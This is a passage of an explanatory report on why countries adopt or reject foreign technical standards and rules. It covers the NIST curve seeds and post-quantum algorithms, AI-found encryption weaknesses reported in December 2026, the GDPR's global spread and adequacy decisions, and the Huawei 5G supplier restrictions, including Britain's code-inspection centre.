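In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic, using the company's AI model Claude, found that there had been no sentence. Solinas or a colleague had used drand48, an ordinary random number generator that comes with many operating systems, and started it from the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed and rejected those that did not give a valid curve. Valsorda wrote his own version and reproduced the published seeds:

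| Curve | Clock time that started the generator (UTC) | Candidate that became the published seed |
|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |

Coincidence cannot explain this. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and trying 8,000 candidates for each second gives about 2³⁹ possibilities, compared with 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds.

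The NSA published only about half of the valid seeds that the generator produced. P-256, for example, comes from the second valid seed in its sequence, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the first. To estimate how much freedom the NSA could have had to pick a weak curve, Valsorda assumed it could choose any second in two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, which gives about a billion (2³⁰) choices. The most serious scenario that Bernstein and Lange had described relied on 2⁷⁰ choices, about a trillion times as many.

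The discovery makes it very unlikely that a weak curve was chosen deliberately. It does not rule out that the NSA knows an attack on elliptic curves in general, but that doubt would also apply to Curve25519. Valsorda previously considered the NIST curves safe but under suspicion, and he now recommends them over Curve25519. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) pointed out that the suspicion had been reasonable, given Dual EC.

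This came 26 years after NIST published the curves, so it cannot be why people kept using them. But it does show that the NSA could easily have avoided the controversy by publishing five clock readings alongside the curves, which would have let anyone repeat the calculation. Without those readings, outsiders could not tell whether the procedure was honest.

### Who follows NIST's post-quantum standards

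A large quantum computer could break RSA and any elliptic curve, no matter who chose the curve. NIST therefore opened another competition in 2016 and accepted 69 entries the following year. Public attacks again eliminated many of them. In 2022 two researchers in Leuven broke SIKE, a fourth-round candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, for digital signatures. European researchers had helped design all three.

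Running the competition openly did not remove all distrust of NIST. In 2022 Bernstein, who had worked on several entries, sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA during the competition. Although he could study every algorithm, he could not see all the advice NIST had received about which to choose.

Britain, Canada and Australia recommend NIST's algorithms to their public bodies. Germany and France accept them as well, on conditions. Three other countries have run selections of their own:

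- **South Korea** began a competition in 2021 and named four winners in January 2025. Officials presented it as a way to build up national expertise and prepare Korean systems for quantum computers.
- **China** invited proposals from around the world in February 2025 for a new generation of commercial ciphers, citing the threat from quantum computers. Some outside experts suspected that Beijing also feared American back doors, but that was not the official reason.
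- **Russia** has a standards committee, TC 26, working on its own designs. Its rules already require state bodies to use cryptography that the security service, the FSB, has certified.

China and Russia had national ciphers long before 2013 and would probably have wanted new ones whatever the NSA had done. Their choice to use national ciphers is therefore weak evidence of how they view NIST's recent conduct.

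South Korea is more informative, because it depends on American military protection and still did not rely on NIST alone. One reason is its experience in the late 1990s, when American export limits left Korean banks with 40-bit browsers and a Korean agency designed a 128-bit cipher called SEED. Foreign browsers did not support SEED, so Koreans had to install extra software that worked only in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and the country's online banking depended on that browser for years. Korea had learned that American supply could be unreliable and that a national cipher could be burdensome. Fear of a planted weakness explains the new selection less well, because three of the four winners rely on the mathematics of lattices, as ML-KEM does, and would give little protection if the NSA had a general method of breaking lattice encryption.

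### Why European agencies want to keep the old algorithms too

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, and its French counterpart, ANSSI, disagree with the NSA about how to introduce the new algorithms. They want most users to run ML-KEM together with an older method, such as an elliptic curve, and mix the two resulting keys so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA does not require this for American national security systems. It says it is confident in the new algorithms, and that combinations add complexity and will need replacing later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is closer to the NSA and treats combinations as a temporary measure.

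The maturity of the algorithms explains these choices better than European distrust of an American standard. Both the BSI and ANSSI allow SLH-DSA on its own, even though NIST standardised both it and ML-KEM on the same day. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades, whereas the agencies regard lattice encryption as young. The BSI also recommended FrodoKEM, a more cautious lattice design that Microsoft researchers helped create and NIST had passed over.

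Combining ML-KEM with an older algorithm reduces how much anyone has to trust NIST. If ML-KEM fails, whether by accident or by design, the older algorithm still protects the message. Companies have mostly chosen to combine the two. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported in October 2025 that over half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum encryption. Most of it combined ML-KEM with the older Curve25519.

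### The American warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of American national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, after AI companies privately told the government of discoveries that weakened some encryption in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their unreleased models had found such weaknesses. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and declined to publish their methods. No agency had named the affected algorithms when KIberblick's *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto* (2026) reviewed the announcements.

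VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US government had also asked the laboratories to pause this research, but could not establish whether all of them did. A day later, Constantin (2026) cited a Reuters report in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work, and that the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at their findings.

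European experts disliked depending on Washington for information. In an interview summarised by Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel asked whether outsiders would ever see the new attacks and expected the most important information to arrive late. Clark and Roussi (2026) reported in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* that officials feared having to treat American intelligence agencies as the final judge of Europe's security.

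British and Australian agencies still joined the American call for a faster transition to post-quantum cryptography (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The European Commission said it shared the concern, and German authorities did not rule out shortening their deadlines (Claessens, 2026, *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*). This required relatively little trust, because these governments already planned to make the change, and acting early on a false alarm would cost them money but not expose their secrets.

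A pause could do more lasting harm to confidence in the standards themselves. Open selection reassures foreigners because anyone who finds a flaw can publish it. The process still worked that way in July 2026, when Anthropic published an attack by its model on HAWK, a signature scheme in another NIST competition. HAWK has since left that competition, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI speeds up Europe's post-quantum encryption race* (2026). If the strongest attackers are now AI models in American laboratories, and the NSA sees their results first, the absence of published attacks on ML-KEM will reassure foreign governments less. Laboratories elsewhere could partly make up for this, and Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones in the field.

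### Openness, lock-in or lack of alternatives

A lack of alternatives explains very little of why other countries kept using American cipher standards. AES was chosen over four other finalists, and free alternatives to P-256 existed from 2005. The three countries that wanted their own post-quantum algorithms had the experts to produce them, although a smaller country might not.

Lock-in accounts for much of the later use of AES and for the survival of P-256 in certificates and phones. It cannot explain why AES and ML-KEM were first adopted, because neither had any users at first. Openness better explains the official decisions. European and Japanese reviewers accepted AES before processors had built-in support for it, and the BSI and ANSSI accepted NIST's newer standards after Snowden's disclosures, with conditions that vary with how well cryptographers understand each algorithm.

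Ordinary users had less choice. ML-KEM spread quickly because Google and other American companies switched it on in browsers and servers, and users in other countries received it in routine updates. Openness may have persuaded experts who could have objected, but ML-KEM spread mostly because of the market position of American software firms.

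## The GDPR and the size of the European market

Large companies have spread European privacy rules abroad by offering the same product everywhere, as American software firms did with the encryption standard ML-KEM. Many governments have also passed laws like Europe's. The size of the European market explains much of this, whether or not other countries trust the EU. The EU's trust in other countries matters more, because the EU decides which of them it trusts with Europeans' personal data, and some have changed their laws to win its approval.

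The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to organisations in the EU, and to those elsewhere that sell to people in the EU or track their behaviour. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to use information about an identifiable person. It must collect no more data than it needs, keep that data secure and normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

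### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU could spread its rules without treaties or the cooperation of other countries. The EU did not adopt the GDPR until 2016, so Bradford cannot have designed the theory to fit it. The effect is de facto when firms follow EU rules in all their markets, and de jure when other governments pass similar laws. In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, listed five conditions for it:

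| Condition | How the GDPR fits |
|---|---|
| A large consumer market | The EU has about 450 million people, and few global companies can afford to leave |
| Regulatory capacity | Every member state has a data protection regulator that can impose large fines |
| The will to set strict rules | The GDPR was stricter than the rules in most other countries. The United States had no general federal privacy law when it took effect |
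| Targets that cannot move away | The rules protect people in the EU, so a company that serves them cannot escape by moving its offices or servers |
| Products that are hard to divide between markets | A company may find it cheaper to run one system for everyone, but many online services can tell where a user is |

The GDPR clearly meets the first four conditions. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* adds that the EU is the world's largest importer of digital services, that its markets are relatively open, and that no other global standards compete with its own.

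The fifth condition is the least certain for the GDPR, and Bradford says it matters most to the theory, because it explains why a company would apply European rules where it does not have to. Bradford argues that the GDPR makes companies build privacy into a product's design, which encourages them to design it once, to the strictest standard. But a company can design one system and still give users different rights depending on their country. In April 2018 Facebook confirmed that it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company's terms to those of its American parent, which meant the GDPR would not cover them. Several American newspapers blocked European readers when the law took effect.

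Other companies could have treated users outside Europe differently but chose not to. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would offer the GDPR's main rights to consumers worldwide. Bradford attributes such choices partly to reputation, since a company may not want to tell its other customers that it takes less care of them than of Europeans. The trust involved in this explanation is customers' trust in the company. Customers elsewhere might welcome the right to delete their data without having an opinion of the EU.

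### Whether companies applied the rules outside Europe

Studies of websites found that GDPR practices spread somewhat beyond Europe but fell far short of a single worldwide standard. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They counted the requests that each site sent to outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services. Sites cut these requests substantially, including sites that the GDPR did not legally bind. Some owners of sites that weren't bound may have been cautious about a law they did not fully understand, and others may have followed changes that their suppliers made for European customers.

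*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked over 27,000 leading websites and found that the number of outside suppliers a site used for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent in the week after the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018 the reduction had disappeared. If the effect faded that quickly for people the law protected, the same kind of change elsewhere may not have lasted either.

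In *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2020), Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues compared 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after the GDPR. Companies inside and outside the EU rewrote their policies extensively, but those based in the EU changed them most. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) examined more directly whether companies extended the new rights to users outside Europe, and found that many American online services gave European users protections they did not offer Americans.

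These results support a limited version of Bradford's theory. The GDPR changed what companies did outside Europe, but many companies treated European users differently from others where they could do so cheaply. The market explanation predicts this, since a company that followed European rules out of respect for European regulators would have less reason to deny Americans the same protections.

### Why other governments passed similar laws

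The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 89 countries with a national data privacy law in early 2012, 120 in early 2017 and 162 in early 2023. The total grew by about six countries a year in the first period and seven in the second, so the GDPR did not greatly speed up the spread of such laws. However, the count leaves out much of what the GDPR may have done, because a country that rewrites an existing law to match the GDPR does not add to the total.

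In a 2012 article, Greenleaf checked about thirty of the earlier laws from outside Europe for ten features that European rules required and the older OECD guidelines did not. The average law had about seven, so European influence was already strong before the GDPR existed.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the GDPR influenced both products and laws abroad. They describe four ways in which EU rules can enter another country's law:

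- The government expects an EU-style law to be of high quality and to suit its own aims.
- The EU promotes its approach in international institutions and negotiations.
- Companies that already follow EU rules make a similar law at home cheaper to introduce, and may lobby for one.
- The EU attaches a reward to the change, for instance in trade rules.

Only the first depends mainly on trust, specifically trust in the EU's competence. The third appears to have operated in the United States. According to a Cato Institute review of Bradford's book, American technology firms went from worrying about the GDPR's costs to lobbying Congress to use it as a model. A study in E-International Relations attributes the GDPR's influence on foreign companies and governments mainly to dependence on the single market.

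According to Bradford, trust matters more for laws than for products. In the interview, Bradford said that foreign governments are comfortable copying the EU only because their own citizens see it as a good example. Bradford also mentioned that EU laws are detailed and available in many languages and that the EU offers technical help, which can save a country with few specialist officials a great deal of work. A ministry might copy the GDPR for these practical reasons even if it did not admire the EU.

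China also has a huge market and strict rules, but comparing it with the EU cannot show that users elsewhere trust the EU more. Bradford pointed out that technology companies do not apply Chinese restrictions on online speech worldwide, and attributed this to the values that companies want customers to associate with them. But the Chinese restrictions differ from the EU's rules in content as well as in origin, and users elsewhere would object to heavy censorship whichever country had invented it.

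### The case against a Brussels effect

Critics dispute how much of this the EU caused. International privacy standards are much older than the GDPR. The OECD published its guidelines in 1980, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation from the EU, opened a binding treaty called Convention 108 for signature the following year. A country whose law resembles the GDPR may have taken the shared principles from either document. The Council of Europe has no single market to offer, yet Uruguay joined the convention in 2013 and other countries outside Europe followed. Membership still has some connection to trade, because under the GDPR the Commission should take it into account when deciding whether data can flow freely to a country.

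Governments also respond to their own citizens. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that privacy was a fundamental right, which put pressure on the government to legislate. The resulting 2023 law shares many ideas with the GDPR but reverses its approach to transfers by letting companies send data abroad unless the government has restricted the destination. This would have been an odd choice if India had mainly wanted the EU's approval.

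A law can also exist for years without anyone to enforce it. Cape Verde passed a European-style law in 2001 but had no working regulator until 2015. Counts like Greenleaf's treat such a law the same as one that regulators apply every day. A government that wants to look modern or please a trading partner with little effort may have good reasons to copy a law and not enforce it.

Bradford's theory is consistent with the point about enforcement, because companies can change their products worldwide even where local law is weak or missing. The website studies partly support this. The theory is also compatible with local demand for privacy, since a government under pressure to act still needs a text to start from. The older treaties do not refute the theory, but they are a harder problem because they make it difficult to say how many of the laws would look different if the EU had been a smaller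 market.

Other critics accept that the EU has great influence but object to how it gets that influence. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, accuses the EU of imposing its rules through conditions on market access. Bradford's reply to this kind of charge is that the EU doesn't need coercion because market forces are sufficient. The difference may seem small to a country that depends on European customers, and on either view the country could adopt the rules without trusting the EU.

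Neither Greenleaf's counts nor the website studies measured what officials abroad thought of the EU. To separate the effect of trust from that of trade, researchers would need to compare countries that export similar amounts to the EU but whose officials differ in how competent or reliable they consider it.

### How South Korea won an adequacy decision

The clearest reward a country can get for following the GDPR is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that the country protects data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's own. Companies can then send personal data there as freely as within the EU. Without an adequacy decision, a company can send personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) only if it provides special protection, for example by signing standard clauses with the recipient, or in a few cases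 relies on an exception.

South Korea spent six years obtaining one:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The government and private companies set up a task force to compare Korean law with EU requirements |
| 2017 | Negotiations began. Two rounds ended without a decision in Korea's favour |
| January 2020 | The National Assembly amended the country's data protection laws |
| August 2020 | The amendments took effect |
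| March 2021 | The two sides concluded their talks |
| December 2021 | The Commission adopted the adequacy decision |

BIIA's *A New Framework for Transfers of Personal Data* describes the amendments as Korea's response to the two failed rounds. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Commission Confirms Adequate Level of Data Protection in South Korea* (2022) says the amendments' main purpose, from the EU's point of view, was to create an independent regulator. During the talks, Korea also agreed to additional rules on telling people how companies use their data and on passing that data to third countries. The Korean regulator can enforce these rules, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *European Commission Adopts South Korea Adequacy Decision* (2021).

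Korean companies no longer needed standard clauses to receive European data, which was a useful addition to the 2011 free trade agreement. The benefit extended beyond Europe because Argentina, Colombia, Israel and Switzerland are among the countries that accept the Commission's list for their own transfers, according to EU Monitor. This creates a network effect, in which each country that relies on the list makes a place on it more valuable to everyone else.

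The order of events is good evidence that access to European data influenced Korea's law, but it was not the only influence. Korea had passed a strict general privacy law in 2011, long before the talks. The 2020 amendments also let companies use data without consent for statistics and research if they first replaced names and other identifying details, a change Korean industry wanted for its own reasons.

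Japan made a narrower concession to get its adequacy decision in January 2019. Ropes & Gray's *EU and Japan Reciprocal Adequacy Decisions* (2019) lists the "supplementary rules" it agreed to, which cover sensitive data, individual rights and onward transfers. The rules applied only to data arriving from the EU, so Japanese companies could owe a European customer more protection than a Japanese one. If Japan had adopted them because it believed Europeans had found the best way to protect privacy, it would probably have extended them to its own citizens too. Limiting them to European data suggests that Japan adopted them for access to the European market.

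Korea's later behaviour is harder to explain by market access, because it already had the EU's approval. After the decision, it amended its law again to give people a general right to withdraw consent and a right to refuse, or demand an explanation of, automated decisions that significantly affect them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, welcomed these changes in its first review of the decision in November 2026. Korea did still have an incentive to stay close to European law, because it knew that the Commission could withdraw its approval. That incentive continues, as the Board now supports a review every four years.

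In all these negotiations the EU was judging whether it could trust the other country, and in some the other country also judged the EU. Japan's arrangement was the first in which each side approved the other, and the EU and Korea have recognised each other's data protection since 2025. In November 2026 the EU and Kenya announced progress towards a similar arrangement, which would be the EU's first with an African country (McGrath and Kassait, 2026, *Joint press statement*). But the EU wrote the original standard, and the other countries changed their laws to meet it.

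### The Schrems judgments

A government that copies the GDPR faces little of the risk that worried ISO's cryptographers, because it can read every word, enforce the law through its own courts and amend it later. In the adoption rule, *d* is close to 1 and *L* is small, so even a government that suspected the EU's motives could copy the text safely. The EU takes a greater risk when it lets data leave, because Europeans cannot easily tell whether an intelligence agency is reading data on a foreign server.

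The Commission first approved data transfers to American companies in 2000, under an arrangement called Safe Harbour, in which the companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles. After the Snowden disclosures of 2013, an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, complained that Facebook was sending his data to a country whose agencies could read it. The European Court of Justice annulled the approval in 2015 (Schrems I). The Commission then approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, which the court annulled in 2020 (Schrems II). *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, attributes both rulings to American surveillance laws and the lack of remedies in American courts.

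As with Simon and Speck, the new information about American surveillance can explain why the first approval failed, while market size cannot. The judges were applying European law rather than giving a general opinion of the United States, but the law required them to decide whether American promises protected Europeans well enough.

The rulings did not stop European companies from using American services. Many had moved their data processing to American cloud providers, and they turned to standard clauses to keep sending data. Those clauses were also legally risky, and in 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for transfers it continued to make under them after Schrems II. The court's distrust changed the legal basis for the transfers more than it reduced European companies' dependence on American suppliers.

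In July 2023 the Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework. By then the United States had promised new limits on surveillance and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval. The court refused in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice.

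On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. This created a new problem because the FTC enforces the companies' promises, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and called on the European Commission to withdraw it. The group also pointed out that the Review Court is part of the US Justice Department and that its independence depends on an executive order that a president can change.

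In July the EDPB asked the Commission to review the framework. Officials on both sides still defended it in November. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported that month that more than 3,700 organisations were participating. Alex Greenstein, who runs the programme at the US Department of Commerce, said the ruling had no practical effect on the FTC's power to enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the Commission was still assessing the situation, and that the ruling did not affect other ways of transferring data, such as standard clauses. Latombe's appeal is pending, and Schrems's lawyers have been drafting another challenge.

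South Korea received approval only after it had set up an independent regulator. The United States has kept its approval, at least for now, even though its Supreme Court weakened the independence of the regulator on which the approval relied. The Commission has more to lose by cutting off the United States than South Korea, because so many European companies use American services, and withdrawing an existing approval is more disruptive than withholding a new one. A difference in trust is an unlikely explanation, given how often the Court of Justice has ruled against American arrangements. Market size and lock-in can therefore influence the EU's judgement of whom to trust, though courts, which do not have to manage the trade relationship, have been less willing to overlook shortcomings.

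### Changes to the GDPR in 2025 and 2026

The EU is now reconsidering parts of the law that other countries copied. In late 2025 it adopted a regulation to speed up cases involving regulators in several member states. This changes how authorities enforce the GDPR but not people's basic rights. The more controversial changes are in the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the GDPR and several other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029.

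The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. The GDPR protects only personal data, so this would have removed some information from the law's reach. European data protection authorities objected, and the member states rejected the change when they agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. However, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that position would let companies use sensitive data to train AI models under certain safeguards, and let websites measure their audience without asking for consent to cookies.

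None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to settle its position before the institutions can negotiate a final text. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* analysed. In November, a coalition of campaign groups again urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

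If the EU relaxes its rules, how other countries react may show why they adopted those rules. A government that wanted only the EU's approval could relax its own law to match, since the Commission requires only protection equivalent to the EU's. If Korea kept its right to refuse automated decisions after the EU had weakened its own version, market access would be a poor explanation for why Korea adopted that right. However, Korean legislators might also leave the law alone because changing it again would be expensive.

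## Huawei and the choice of 5G suppliers

European governments also have to decide which foreign companies they trust to build their mobile networks. Almost every country uses the same specification for fifth-generation (5G) mobile service. Engineers from the Chinese company Huawei did much of the work on it, but many of those countries do not want Huawei's equipment. Using the specification and buying the equipment carry very different risks, because anyone can read a specification, while an operator depends on its equipment supplier for years.

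### Chinese engineering in the shared specification

3GPP, the body that maintains the GSM specifications, also writes those for 5G. Companies from many countries send engineers to its meetings and argue over whose methods to use. In 2016 they disagreed about error correction, in which a transmitter adds extra bits so that the receiver can work out the original message when the signal arrives with mistakes. Huawei backed polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had invented, while the American company Qualcomm and others preferred an older method. 3GPP chose the older method for users' data and polar codes for the signals that control the connection. 5G phones therefore use a method that Huawei promoted, even in countries that ban its equipment.

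Accepting polar codes did not require trust in China. Huawei's main competitors, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, could test the method and write their own software for it. Huawei can charge royalties on its patents, but they give it no access to networks that other companies build. Countries also had little choice, since 5G had no rival specification and a purely national one would probably have been used only in its own country, as TD-SCDMA was. The spread of 5G is therefore weak evidence of whether others trusted China.

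The US government made the same distinction. In May 2019 it restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei, and some companies held back in standards meetings for fear of breaking the rules. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed the rules to let them share technology with Huawei when writing standards. The government wanted Huawei out of mobile networks, but it did not want American engineers to leave drafting the standards to Huawei.

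### What governments feared from the equipment

American officials feared that the Chinese government could order Huawei to spy on its customers or shut down their networks. In 2012, a committee of the US House of Representatives called the company a threat to national security. A 2017 Chinese law added to the suspicion because it requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services and hand over information.

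Huawei had already supplied 4G equipment to many Western countries without causing as much alarm. Friis and Lysne (2021), in *Huawei, 5G and Security*, explain why an attacker who switched off a 5G network could stop much more than telephone calls. The designers of 5G intended one network to carry traffic that had previously used several, including the radio systems of the emergency services and armed forces. They also designed it to support vast numbers of connected devices and remotely controlled machines. These uses increased *L* in the adoption rule, so a government could become more reluctant to buy from Huawei without changing its opinion of China.

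In principle a buyer can inspect equipment instead of trusting the seller, but Friis and Lysne doubt that anyone can do this thoroughly. They cite an estimate that a full analysis of Microsoft Windows would take one person between 35 and 350 years, even with the source code and assuming they made no mistakes. Inspectors have to start again whenever the supplier issues new software, and operators can't just refuse updates, because many of them fix security holes. Virus scanners don't solve the problem either, because they compare a suspect system with a healthy one, and no healthy one exists if the manufacturer put in the malicious code.

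Monitoring network equipment while it runs catches some attacks. Large data leaks are easier to notice than slow ones, and researchers have shown that some slow leaks are undetectable. Sabotage is usually obvious, but only after the damage is done. A buyer therefore has to trust the supplier, and any government that can give the supplier orders, for as long as the equipment stays in the network.

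### The British centre that inspected Huawei's code

Britain tried inspecting Huawei's products. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where about 40 people examined the products it sold to British operators. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence service staff, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say over what they examined. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported to the government.

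According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre evaluated 42 individual products and four larger installations in 2019. When its staff found a fault, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. In rare cases they could delay giving Huawei the full details until Britain had dealt with the risk, and they did so in 2019. This arrangement allowed for the possibility that Huawei could not be trusted with news of faults in its own products.

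The centre also had to check that it was examining the right software. Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler turns into the software that runs on the equipment. Finding no faults in the source code means little if the operators have installed software built from different code. The centre therefore tried to match the source code to the installed software, a test known as binary equivalence. By the end of 2019 it had succeeded for eight product builds, but each match took special effort because Huawei's normal production process did not make matching easy.

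The board's judgement worsened between its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and its *Annual Report 2021* (2021):

| Report | Period covered | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–16 | The centre's work had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security |
| 2018 | 2017–18 | The board could give only limited assurance of this |
| 2019 | 2018 | Limited assurance again, with further significant faults in Huawei's engineering |
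| 2020 | 2019 | Limited assurance again, with little progress on the earlier faults |
| 2021 | 2020 | Huawei had repaired many known faults, but the overall quality of its products had not improved |

Many of the problems were basic. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the centre had to analyse each separately. Much of the equipment ran an operating system whose maker was about to end normal support. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019, and a further 35 per cent by the end of 2020. When Huawei repaired some critical faults in its broadband equipment, it introduced another major one. The company had promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software, but the critical faults were in a product that had already been through the improvement programme.

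The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. Li and Soo had reported the same conclusion in their South China Morning Post article on the 2019 findings. The faults were ordinary mistakes that many kinds of attacker could exploit. This was only slightly reassuring about Huawei's intentions, because a government that wanted to break into a network would have less need to plant a weakness if it could find plenty of accidental ones.

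Inspection therefore reduced confidence in Huawei's competence but did not show what China might do. The centre examined only Huawei's products, so it is also hard to say how much worse Huawei was than its competitors. The NCSC still thought the centre was the best way to manage the risk. It could offer limited assurance largely because, through the centre's work, Britain understood the defects fairly well.

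### Why Britain changed its mind in 2020

In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 per cent of 5G base stations. It kept the company out of the core, the central part of the network that directs traffic, and away from sites such as nuclear facilities. These restrictions limited the damage Huawei could do if the inspectors missed something. Six months later the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and, by 2027, to remove what they already had.

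The official explanation was a change in American sanctions. Since May 2019 Huawei had been on the Entity List, which restricts what listed companies can buy from American suppliers. In May 2020 the United States extended the restrictions to some products made abroad with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around other components, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer give enough assurance about some products. The sanctions also covered the centre, which had trouble obtaining testing tools until Huawei moved it into a separate company in November 2020.

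Friis and Lysne report that some observers thought Britain had simply given in to American pressure. The US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had warned that the United States might share less intelligence with countries that used Huawei in their networks. The oversight board gives some support to the technical explanation. It reported that the centre had begun examining redesigned products in late 2019 and found that they would need more work, but it published this in September 2020, two months after the decision.

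We cannot tell from Britain's reversal whether the difficulty of inspection or Washington's determination mattered more, because the same American measure made inspection harder and showed how determined Washington was. The reversal does show that a third country can change a buyer's decision without changing the buyer's opinion of the supplier. In the adoption rule, the sanctions lowered *d*, the chance of finding a weakness, and a supplier that had been barely acceptable became unacceptable. The public has since had less information about the remaining equipment. Total Telecom reported that the government had not published the annual findings since 2021.

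### The American campaign for trusted suppliers

The United States wanted other governments to judge suppliers by their home country as well as their products. In May 2019 representatives of 32 countries, including the United States, Japan, Israel and many European states, met in Prague and produced the Prague Proposals. The proposals advised governments to consider how far a foreign state might influence a supplier, "notably in relation to its model of governance". They also suggested checking whether the supplier's home country had agreements on security, cybercrime or data protection, such as an EU adequacy decision.

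The text did not name China, but few Chinese companies could have done well on these criteria. Huawei could improve its software, but it could not change China's system of government or negotiate a security treaty with Norway. The proposals turned a judgement about a country's trustworthiness into criteria that officials could write into procurement rules.

In April 2020 Pompeo announced a plan to keep communications with American embassies off Chinese equipment. It grew into the Clean Network, a programme that also aimed to exclude Chinese companies from app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. The State Department listed countries and telephone companies that had joined. In 2019 and 2020 all the NATO members in central and eastern Europe except Hungary signed joint declarations on 5G security with the United States. These governments relied heavily on American protection against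 Russia, so they may have signed as much because they needed Washington's goodwill as because they trusted its warnings.

In January 2020 the EU published its own list of measures for reducing security risks, called the 5G toolbox. Governments could restrict suppliers they considered high-risk, exclude them from critical parts of the network, and make sure operators did not depend on a single company. The toolbox was voluntary and did not mention China. Friis and Lysne argue that Europeans accepted the American concern about 5G without accepting the wider American confrontation with China.

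Norway and Sweden show how much the wording of a restriction could matter. In 2019 Norway required at least half of each network's 5G base stations to come from countries with which it had security cooperation. Operators could have bought the other half from Huawei, but using two suppliers would probably have been expensive and technically awkward, and none chose Huawei. Friis and Lysne found no public complaint from China. In October 2020 Sweden's regulator explicitly barred Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, from new 5G installations. Huawei challenged the ban in court, and China threatened to take "all necessary measures". Even the chief executive of Ericsson, which stood to gain from the ban, criticised it, possibly because Ericsson had investments in China.

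### Which countries restricted Huawei

Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei*, looked for patterns in these decisions across 70 countries, roughly the top third of the world's economies without the United States and China. They searched Google News for reports on each country, usually relied on three or four articles, and gave it a score based on its position on 15 October 2021:

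| Score | Position on Huawei's 5G equipment | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full use | 18 | Hungary, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia |
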